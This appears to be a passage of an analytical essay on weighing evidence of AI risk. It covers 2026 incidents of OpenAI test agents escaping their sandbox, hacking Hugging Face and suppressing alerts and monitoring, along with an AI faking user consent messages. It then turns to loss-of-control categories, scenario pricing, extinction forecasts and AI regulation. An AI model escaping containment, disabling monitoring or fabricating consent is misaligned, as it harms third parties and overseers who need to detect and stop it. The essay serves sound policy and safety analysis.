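Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of a computer cluster there. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and no court has tested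 the allegations.

In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If so, this is closer to the Skynet plot than the break-in was, because people rely on alerts and monitoring to find out that a system needs stopping.

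The R Street Institute column that told readers to relax about terminators mentions a much larger number, the 1,664 "real-world loss of control incidents" in 2026 counted by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group. In one of them, an AI inserted fake messages into a conversation to make it look as if the user had given consent. A count like this can show that the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but not how often, because nobody has compared it with the number of conversations and tasks in which nothing went wrong.

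### How far an incident should change a belief

A likelihood ratio can be used to compare a staged result with an incident, but only for a precisely stated claim. "AI agents sometimes exceed their authority" is too weak to be useful here, since a single confirmed case proves it. A better claim is that *current training yields agents that act outside their authorised scope*, meaning that the methods leading companies now use commonly produce such agents, and that the July agents were not just the product of one unlucky training run.

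The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a person initially gives the claim a 5 per cent chance of being true. A staged test has a 90 per cent chance of finding misbehaviour if the claim is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, because researchers build such tests to provoke misbehaviour and a model may simply follow the story. The chance of an unplanned incident within a given year is 50 per cent if the claim is true, since agents may misbehave unnoticed, and 5 per cent if it is false.

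It is easiest to see the effect by imagining 2,000 possible worlds, of which the claim is true in 100.

| What a person has observed | Worlds where the claim is true | Worlds where it is false | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5 per cent |
| The staged result | 90 | 1,140 | about 7 per cent |
| The unplanned incident | 50 | 95 | about 34 per cent |

The staged result is likely in both kinds of world, so observing it rules out few of them. Its likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The incident is less likely than the staged result even when the claim is true, but it is stronger evidence because it would be surprising if the claim were false. Its ratio is 50 divided by 5, or 10.

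The result therefore depends on the 5 per cent in the last step. Someone who believes that one careless company could easily cause such an incident with a badly trained model might put that figure at 25 per cent. The ratio then falls to 2, and their final estimate should be just under 10 per cent instead of 34. Learning that other companies have had similar incidents should raise the estimate again, because one company's carelessness explains those less well. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI's spokesman, replying to the lawsuit in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, called the problem one that "every major AI lab" had identified. This may help OpenAI's defence, but if true, it is also evidence for the broader and more worrying claim.

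Multiplying by ten again for each of the 80 alleged incidents would also be wrong. They happened at one company, probably with related models and some of the same faulty software, so after the first few, the others are much less surprising. The same is true of the 700 agents in July, most of which ran on one model and read one another's messages.

### Why the update does not reach extinction

People who hear that the July breach raised the probability of another claim from 5 to 34 per cent may wrongly conclude that the probability of "AI will destroy humanity" is now 34 per cent too. They may also feel that this statement has become about seven times more believable, which is right only under special assumptions.

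Suppose, again for illustration, that AI could destroy humanity only if current training yields agents that exceed their authority, and that even then the chance is 1 in 100. The incident raises the probability that training yields such agents from 5 to 34 per cent, so the probability of destruction rises about sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.34 per cent. That is still small, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the 1 in 100 figure.

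The breach provides little evidence about that number. An extinction would require agents with the means to kill everyone, a goal that killing everyone would serve, and people who failed to respond over a much longer period. In July the agents were after a test score, and they lost their access to Hugging Face within days. The slow detection might be a reason to raise the 1 in 100, or the successful containment a reason to lower it, but either argument would need its own evidence and likelihoods. The ratio of 10 doesn't apply here because it was for a claim about training.

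### Deviation or loss of control?

Bonta and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both speak of losing control, but many researchers use the phrase for something much worse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them concrete enough to have an estimated cost. From these they derived three categories:

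- **Deviation** covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest price.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
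- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm on the largest scale, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took this figure from a US government threshold for a national-level event and adjusted it for inflation. They describe their boundaries as approximate, and they do not count a deviation as loss of control.

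They wrote before the incidents of 2026, but the Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation when judged by its cost. Hugging Face said that agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability, and that other customers' material was unaffected. Repairs and investigations cost money, but nothing the company described comes close to 1.4 billion dollars. The outside chatbot and the fake messages are deviations too, and no known incident comes close to the strict category.

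The breach fits the definition badly in another way. Stix and colleagues want to measure both an event's severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. But because published scenarios contain little about persistence, they used the same cost estimate for both. Their scale therefore has no proper place for an event that does little damage but is hard to stop. According to OpenAI, its agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and the company rebuilt the affected software in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing. The agents had a new message board running within days. The event was not severe, but its persistence should worry people more, and Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

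The category also depends on which definition an official uses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The July agents were not under reliable direction, so the breach would count on a literal reading, although Stix and colleagues think the code's drafters had larger events in mind. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The July breach doesn't meet that definition, because Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access and OpenAI could end the test. If a headline reports 80 losses of control, all of them may meet the code's definition without any meeting the report's.

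### Skynet Day and its rivals

Some people call 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, "Skynet Day". According to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP, a Washington radio station, *The Terminator* now looks more like a forecast, though the real Skynet is not at hand. The film did badly as a forecast. Its 1991 sequel dates Skynet's attack to 29 August 1997, as the same article notes. The comparison is more useful for showing that two of the story's premises now have real examples: a system can find means nobody gave it, and people may be slow to stop it.

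The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the comparison. Bonta writes of "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim is well supported. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled the trouble in early July didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

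Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a different account, in which its own security alert went off on 19 July, and it made the connection the next day and then notified Hugging Face. The discrepancy matters for judging how well the company's monitoring worked, though even in OpenAI's version the alert came eight days after agents had got into Hugging Face's servers.

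Poor containment and rogue AI are compatible explanations, though Bonta presents them as alternatives. Agents with a fixed objective and no acceptable way to give up will tend to look for a way round the rules, and a poorly contained test environment lets them find one. If either cause were absent, the breach probably wouldn't have happened. Bonta's argument needs both, since his complaint also describes models that behave unpredictably and deceptively. His reading does assign responsibility well. "The AI went rogue" can sound as if nobody were to blame, whereas people at OpenAI chose the objective, relaxed the safeguards and kept the tests going.

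One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The breach by itself offers little support for that forecast. If the complaint is accurate, the later incidents suggest that smaller warnings are still coming, and the main difficulty seems to be getting anyone to act on them.

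In his column for the R Street Institute, Steven Greenhut accepts the 1,664 incidents and even compares them to the moments before Skynet becomes self-aware. He replies that every technology has good and bad sides, and that people need to manage the bad. That is reasonable, but the claim that terminators aren't coming yet is about the far end of the Apollo scale, while nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about the near end. Cheng (2026) draws a better conclusion from this gap in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, arguing that the companies building the models need oversight whatever one believes about extinction.

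To help separate the effects of the objective from those of the containment, researchers could rerun the July model in a secure copy of the same environment and give half the agents full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If those agents stopped looking for ways out, the fixed objective was the main cause. If they kept looking, the cause was probably something more general in their training, and better test design would not be enough. Nobody can run this experiment for now. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that even its own researchers couldn't use it.

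## Turning scenarios into probabilities and losses

The people who investigated the 2026 incidents had transcripts and server records to count, but no such records exist for a much larger AI disaster because none has happened. An insurer or regulator must either ignore that risk or assign probabilities and losses to an invented scenario. American insurers already do part of this for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

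### A bomb in Atlanta

In 2024 the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023. The request specified the street corner, the amounts of radioactive caesium and explosives, the wind, and the neighbourhoods under the plume. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment.

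No such bomb has ever gone off in any city, but an insurer can still estimate its losses from one in Atlanta because it knows which buildings and employers it covers inside the plume. The request did not require an estimate of how likely the attack was.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this routinely for AI disasters and adding the missing probability. (Daniel Carpenter, who studies government at Harvard, is not related to the survey of Americans about killer robots, which was by Charli Carpenter.) They point out that in medicine, analysts mostly know what can go wrong. A new drug may damage the liver more or less often than expected, but doctors know what liver damage is and what it costs. Nobody has a comparable list of what can go wrong with advanced AI. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen,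 which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

### Writers, underwriters and an agency

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that, in the paper's phrase, "God alone knows". Events can move only toward the observed class. Writing a story about an unimagined event makes it an imagined one, and an imagined event becomes observed when it happens, as when AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers in 2026. The aim is to shrink the unimagined class faster than waiting for disasters would.

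One cycle has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who judge risks for insurers, estimate how likely the catastrophe is within a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
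4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events into one estimate.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

In one of the paper's sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the city shuts the system down. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In this story, it could be the terrorist's request to the model. A government could adopt a rule now that requires security agencies to check laboratories and warn the transit authority if anyone makes such a request. This heuristic use of the story has some value even if the underwriters' figures turn out to be poor.

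### Adding up the losses

To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, with i running from 1 to N(t)

Here t is a length of time, N(t) is the number of catastrophes during it, and Zᵢ is the loss from catastrophe number i. The sign Σ means "add up", so X(t) is the total loss. If two catastrophes in a decade cost $4 billion and $16 billion, then N(10) is 2 and X(10) is $20 billion.

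Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so the underwriters supply two averages: the number of catastrophes per year, written λ (lambda), and the loss per catastrophe, written ξ (xi). The expected total is λ × t × ξ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of catastrophe happens once in fifty years on average, so that λ is 0.02, and costs $10 billion. The expected loss over ten years is then

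0.02 × 10 × $10 billion = $2 billion.

Losses in a typical decade are far from this average. The model gives an 82 per cent chance of no catastrophe and an 18 per cent chance of at least one, each costing about $10 billion. An insurer that set aside $2 billion would have far too much or far too little, so Carpenter and colleagues also estimate how widely total losses can vary.

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive at a steady average rate, and that one doesn't make another more likely. Real attacks often come in clusters, for instance after hackers discover a new weakness, and damage to a power grid spreads to transport and banks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and say a modified model could handle it, but they don't develop one.

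### What the proofs compare

The main mathematical result shows how much an analyst underestimates yearly losses if they don't speculate systematically and notice only some of the imagined risks. If π is the chance that the analyst takes a given risk into account, their estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. In the example above, the imagined catastrophe has an expected cost of $0.2 billion a year. If smaller disasters that have already been observed add $0.1 billion a year and π is 25 per cent, the analyst would estimate losses of $0.15 billion a year instead of $0.3 billion.

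| Expected loss per year, in billions of dollars | Observed events | Imagined events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' estimate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Estimate by the analyst who doesn't speculate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Truth, if the underwriters' λ is ten times too high | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The analyst falls short of the underwriters by $0.15 billion, which matches the formula. But the shortfall in the proof is relative to the method's own estimate, not the truth. In the last row, the analyst who ignored most of the imagined risk comes much closer to the truth than the underwriters, though for no good reason.

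Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of losses, and concede that without an actual catastrophe "there is no reality check". But in that part of the model they assume that the mistakes average to zero. The most important thing to know about the method is whether underwriters who price AI catastrophes would be right on average, which can't be worked out algebraically.

Other results suggest when to stop commissioning stories. Another story is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing it and estimating its probability and losses. If other people gradually learn about the same risks anyway, speculation helps most in the early rounds. Both results are sensible, but an agency could probably have guessed them.

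### Why the writers should not set the odds

Writers try to make a disaster believable, which makes it hard for them to judge how probable it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want a separate group of underwriters, who can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low λ. They worry about what they call a red line event, one with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. The underwriters should correct for writers who are too anxious, but if both groups are too anxious, their estimates can cross that line by mistake. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one.

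The paper assumes this independence without demonstrating it. The two groups could work for different employers and still read the same newspapers, attend the same conferences and have the same fears. Even a detached underwriter has to read the story, and vivid detail tends to make an event seem more likely. An agency could measure this effect by giving half the underwriters the full story and the other half a one-line summary. If the underwriters who read the full story give a much higher λ, the difference probably comes from the writing.

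Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to. The chance of a radiological bomb at that corner of Atlanta at eleven o'clock on that Tuesday is practically zero. An underwriter asked for a probability has to decide which group of events the scenario represents, which might be any radiological bomb in Atlanta or any in an American city. These have very different probabilities, and if two scenarios represent overlapping groups, the agency will count some losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter to an estimate but don't answer the question. The Atlanta request avoids most of the problem because it covers only losses, and the exact street corner is useful for estimating those.

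They also see a risk in publishing the stories. Terrorists might learn from them, and so might an AI system trying to do something its overseers had not prepared for. Some stories might have to stay secret, but then fewer outsiders could check them. An agency with many of these stories on file may also become too confident that it has thought of everything.

Their last warning is that an exercise in which the world ends does not by itself justify the most restrictive regulation, and that anyone who stages one should also consider how people would fight back. The formula shows why. If a story puts the loss at $100 trillion and λ is one in a million per year, the expected loss is $100 million a year, a small sum for a large government. If λ is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The decision therefore depends on λ, because the story's writer can make the loss as large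 as they like.

### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) doubt that anyone can supply that number for the worst case. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* begins with an invented forecast, an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the forecast is about AI, because numbers usually come from some method, so a guess stated as a number gets more trust than it deserves. A private company may act on a guess, but a government must justify restricting what people can do, for example by stopping developers from releasing models openly.

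Most estimates of risk use a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer counts accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

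A forecaster who has no reference class can sometimes reason from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. The minor AI incidents of 2026 can't be extrapolated in the same way, because an AI that caused extinction would differ from the July agents in more than scale, whereas a large asteroid does what a small one does with more energy. No accepted theory describes how quickly the frequency of AI incidents falls as they get worse.

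Without either, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
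|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 per cent | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38 per cent | 1 per cent |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people cannot use track records to decide whom to trust about rare disasters, because nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates them. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both always know the true probability of an event, but G never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Under the usual scoring rules, showing that F is better would take about a hundred million or about a trillion forecasts, depending on the rule.

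That conclusion is too strong, because counting how many of the events happen is a quicker check than comparing scores. Of 2,000 events to which G gave 1 per cent, about 20 should happen if G is right, but on the essay's own assumptions only about 10 will, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Only one forecast in a hundred falls into this group, so the check needs around 200,000 forecasts altogether. No individual could make that many, though a forecasting platform might collect them. The missing reference class is the more serious objection, because even a perfect record on rare election results and storms would not show that the skill carries over to AI.

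Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the probability estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some in the AI safety community may state a high probability to show commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the upper end of their range. There are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on the people who want restrictions.

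Their objection to dark speculation is strongest where λ has no factual basis. For a scenario in which an agent shuts down a regional power grid, an underwriter could estimate the cost from past blackouts and, very roughly, the frequency from the incidents that companies and researchers have counted. For human extinction, the underwriter would have no more evidence than the forecasters in the tournament had. The method therefore seems more useful for disasters that an insurer could survive.

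### Replies to the objection

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who helped write up the tournament's results, replied within weeks. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. The paper's automatic summary lists two of the reasons, which are that people can use them to see who is repeatedly right about AI progress and that they complement scenario planning. The first reason holds for questions that are answered within a few years, such as when an AI will pass some test. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that sort, and no one would be alive to credit a correct forecast of extinction.

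A better argument for stating a number, even a bad one, is that listeners learn what the speaker believes, though they learn nothing about AI from it. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she meant a risk roughly as high as the chance of rolling a six.

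A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also counts against the essay's own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies raise it. They could reply that comparing risks is easier than putting a figure on them, since someone can know that ice makes a road more dangerous without knowing how many cars will crash. That is fair, but their opponents could also argue, without giving a probability, that a restriction lowers the risk.

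Another reader asked what the probability should assume about human action. For an asteroid, an analyst can work out the danger if nobody acts and the danger if people try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making products that work. A single figure of 5 per cent may already account for all the precautions people will take. If so, a legislator can't use it to judge whether another precaution would help, however careful the forecast. The remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one with a proposed law and one without it.

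Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments should act. They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

### Planning without an agreed probability

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, who take fast AI progress very seriously, reached a similar position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of attempts to predict when AGI will arrive. They received feedback from both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked the work. The models sometimes invented references, which the researchers removed.

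Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have moved earlier across different methods, but the methods are immature. Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound similar. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of amateurs, or from predictions that had already failed. Since AGI has not arrived, no forecast of its arrival has been confirmed.

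Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and planners should do the same for plausible AI scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which existing preparations are inadequate. Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding beforehand which signals would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

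This is good advice for cheap preparations, but it still relies on probability, because "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of likelihood. An agency that could list hundreds of plausible catastrophes but afford to prepare for only ten must compare their likelihoods, at least roughly, or choose by habit or by which story is most exciting. The Taiwan comparison also has limits. Planners know a great deal about the ships, missiles and governments that would be involved. Unlike a contingency plan, which mostly binds the people who write it, a restriction on AI developers binds outsiders. How probable a disaster must be to justify such a restriction is a separate question.

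Sarma and colleagues agree with the reader who asked about human action. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because an official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent probability still can't tell whether a decision would change that probability. They recommend forecasting how the outlook would differ under different policies.

They are less careful about fiction. They write that science fiction has "demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change", and cite cyberspace, social media and the attention economy as ideas that novelists explored first. But these are three successes from a genre with thousands of published futures. Measuring predictive value would require choosing the stories before knowing whether their predictions came true, and counting the failures too. The three examples show only that novelists sometimes think of things early, which is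 a good reason to read fiction for ideas.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, suits such a count better than most stories about AI because it has dates. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will be enough to reach AGI within a few years. In it, the AI systems of 2025 improve quickly and take over more and more AI research, which makes them improve faster still. The story then splits into two endings. Either developers slow down and people keep control, or they race ahead and AI wipes out humanity.

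A companion forecast used METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can finish by themselves half the time, based on how long those tasks take a human professional. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently it seemed to be growing faster. Sarma and colleagues report that agents would complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if the 2019–2025 trend continued, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster rate. Readers can check these projections against later measurements. In December 2025, METR put one leading model at nearly five hours, above the long-run trend.

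If a grader finds that the early chapters are mostly right but events are running at half the speed, a development the story places two years after publication should take about four. The slower pace doesn't in itself make either the catastrophic ending or the other one less likely, though people would have longer to prepare.

When a story's early chapters come true, its catastrophe becomes somewhat more likely, but as with the Hugging Face breach, only because an earlier step has become more likely. Here that step is fast progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the story's fast path a 20 per cent chance and thinks catastrophe would follow in one case out of ten on that path and never otherwise. The chance of catastrophe is then 2 per cent. Suppose also that the early chapters had a 60 per cent chance of coming true on the fast path and a 20 per cent chance on a slower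 one. After they come true, the chance of the fast path rises to about 43 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to about 4.3 per cent, which is roughly double what it was but still low.

Correct early chapters can't change the one-in-ten probability, because both endings share them. A reader who says "they were right about 2025, so they are probably right about extinction" could use the same evidence for the happy ending. Many people also published scenarios of AI progress at different speeds, so one of them was bound to fit the first year fairly well and attract attention for it. *AI 2027* deserves more credit than a lucky guess, because it gave dates in advance and explained its reasoning, but a grader should score the other scenarios too.

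The two endings differ in whether very capable systems obey their developers, and whether developers slow down when the systems don't, so people need evidence about both to learn which ending is more likely. METR's measure of task length doesn't cover either, because an agent that works for a week without help may or may not obey its developers. The breach at Hugging Face, and what OpenAI did about the warnings before it, are more relevant.

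## How much evidence a regulation needs

A legislator may have to vote on an AI bill years before anyone knows which ending of *AI 2027* was closer to the truth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The 2025 edition warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

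The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on harm from AI-generated media robust, but what people know about the dangers of future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They used only material published before December 2025, so they did not consider the Hugging Face breach.

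An evidentiary standard is the amount and kind of evidence a government requires before adopting a rule. The best-known dispute over the right standard for AI took place in California in 2024, and both sides said the evidence supported them.

### SB 1047 and the word "evidence"

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most advanced models write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state's attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

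Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of harms such as discrimination. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she also objected that the bill relied on standardised tests nobody had yet developed. A week later she and other Californian Democrats told Governor Gavin Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing such risks were "still in their infancy", as Roll Call (2024) reported. NetChoice, the technology industry's trade association, and other opponents called the harms "entirely theoretical" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), arguing that nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties.

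That was true, but it is true of every new kind of disaster before it first happens. It would count against the bill only if we would expect such a disaster, were it ever going to happen, to have happened by 2024. Lofgren's point about the missing tests was better, since a developer can't comply with a standard that doesn't exist.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). But he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Another of his objections did not depend on evidence of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California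 AI bill* (2024), he disliked that the bill regulated large systems even when they did basic jobs and ignored whether anyone used them in risky places. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

Appeals to evidence settled little here, because hardly anyone in politics opposes using it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both ordered agencies to base policy on evidence. The paper distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice. By that definition, nearly everybody quoted on SB 1047 was an issue advocate, including Wiener.

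Newsom commissioned the analysis he had called for, and one of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. Nine months after the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that evidence had grown both for loss-of-control concerns and for the concern that models could help novices make weapons. It had grown even in the three months since the report's draft. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Wiener then cited the finding in his office's press release for his next bill, SB 53.

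The report's findings show a weakness in requiring evidence before regulating. Much of the new evidence came from documents that AI companies had chosen to publish, and without them the trajectory would have looked flatter than it was. The findings don't show that SB 1047 was well drafted, and the report took no position on any bill.

### Evidence that nobody has to produce

The central argument of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is that a government may never get the evidence it wants if it demands strong evidence before adopting any rule, including rules that would make companies disclose what they know.

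They think the existing evidence is also a biased sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers couldn't learn from them. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a model insults a group of people, but it takes far more work to find out whether it describes them in subtly worse terms. A long safe period can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch. Many AI researchers work for, or take money from, companies that regulation would affect.

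Their historical examples are tobacco and oil, which Bommasani and colleagues describe in more detail. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. But the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide in the air could rise by a quarter by 2000, and that the ice caps might melt as a result. The oil industry also kept emphasising doubt in public.

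Casper and colleagues then print three quotations with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess the speakers. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren and her colleagues on SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves very little, because people who ask for more evidence use the same words whether or not the evidence exists.

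The tobacco case also supports a narrower lesson than Casper and colleagues draw from it. The evidence against smoking was strong by the mid-1950s and would have met a demanding standard. Action was delayed because the industry hid its own results and paid to confuse the public about other research. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but not for acting on weak evidence. Climate change is a closer match, since scientists predicted the damage before they could observe it, although they had well-tested physics to work from. Both examples come from a list of alarms that turned out to be right, and a fair comparison would include false alarms.

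In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) largely agrees with Casper and colleagues and adds another difference between the AI and tobacco industries. Some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products, which tobacco executives did not. She offers the cynical explanation that executives who make the problem sound hard enough may persuade governments to let them regulate themselves.

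Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. They list fifteen process duties and institutions, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks governments to set up developer reporting that generates evidence.

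Companies have a reason not to keep such records voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design fault may later win the case for a plaintiff. A legal duty to document dangers removes the advantage of having nothing in writing.

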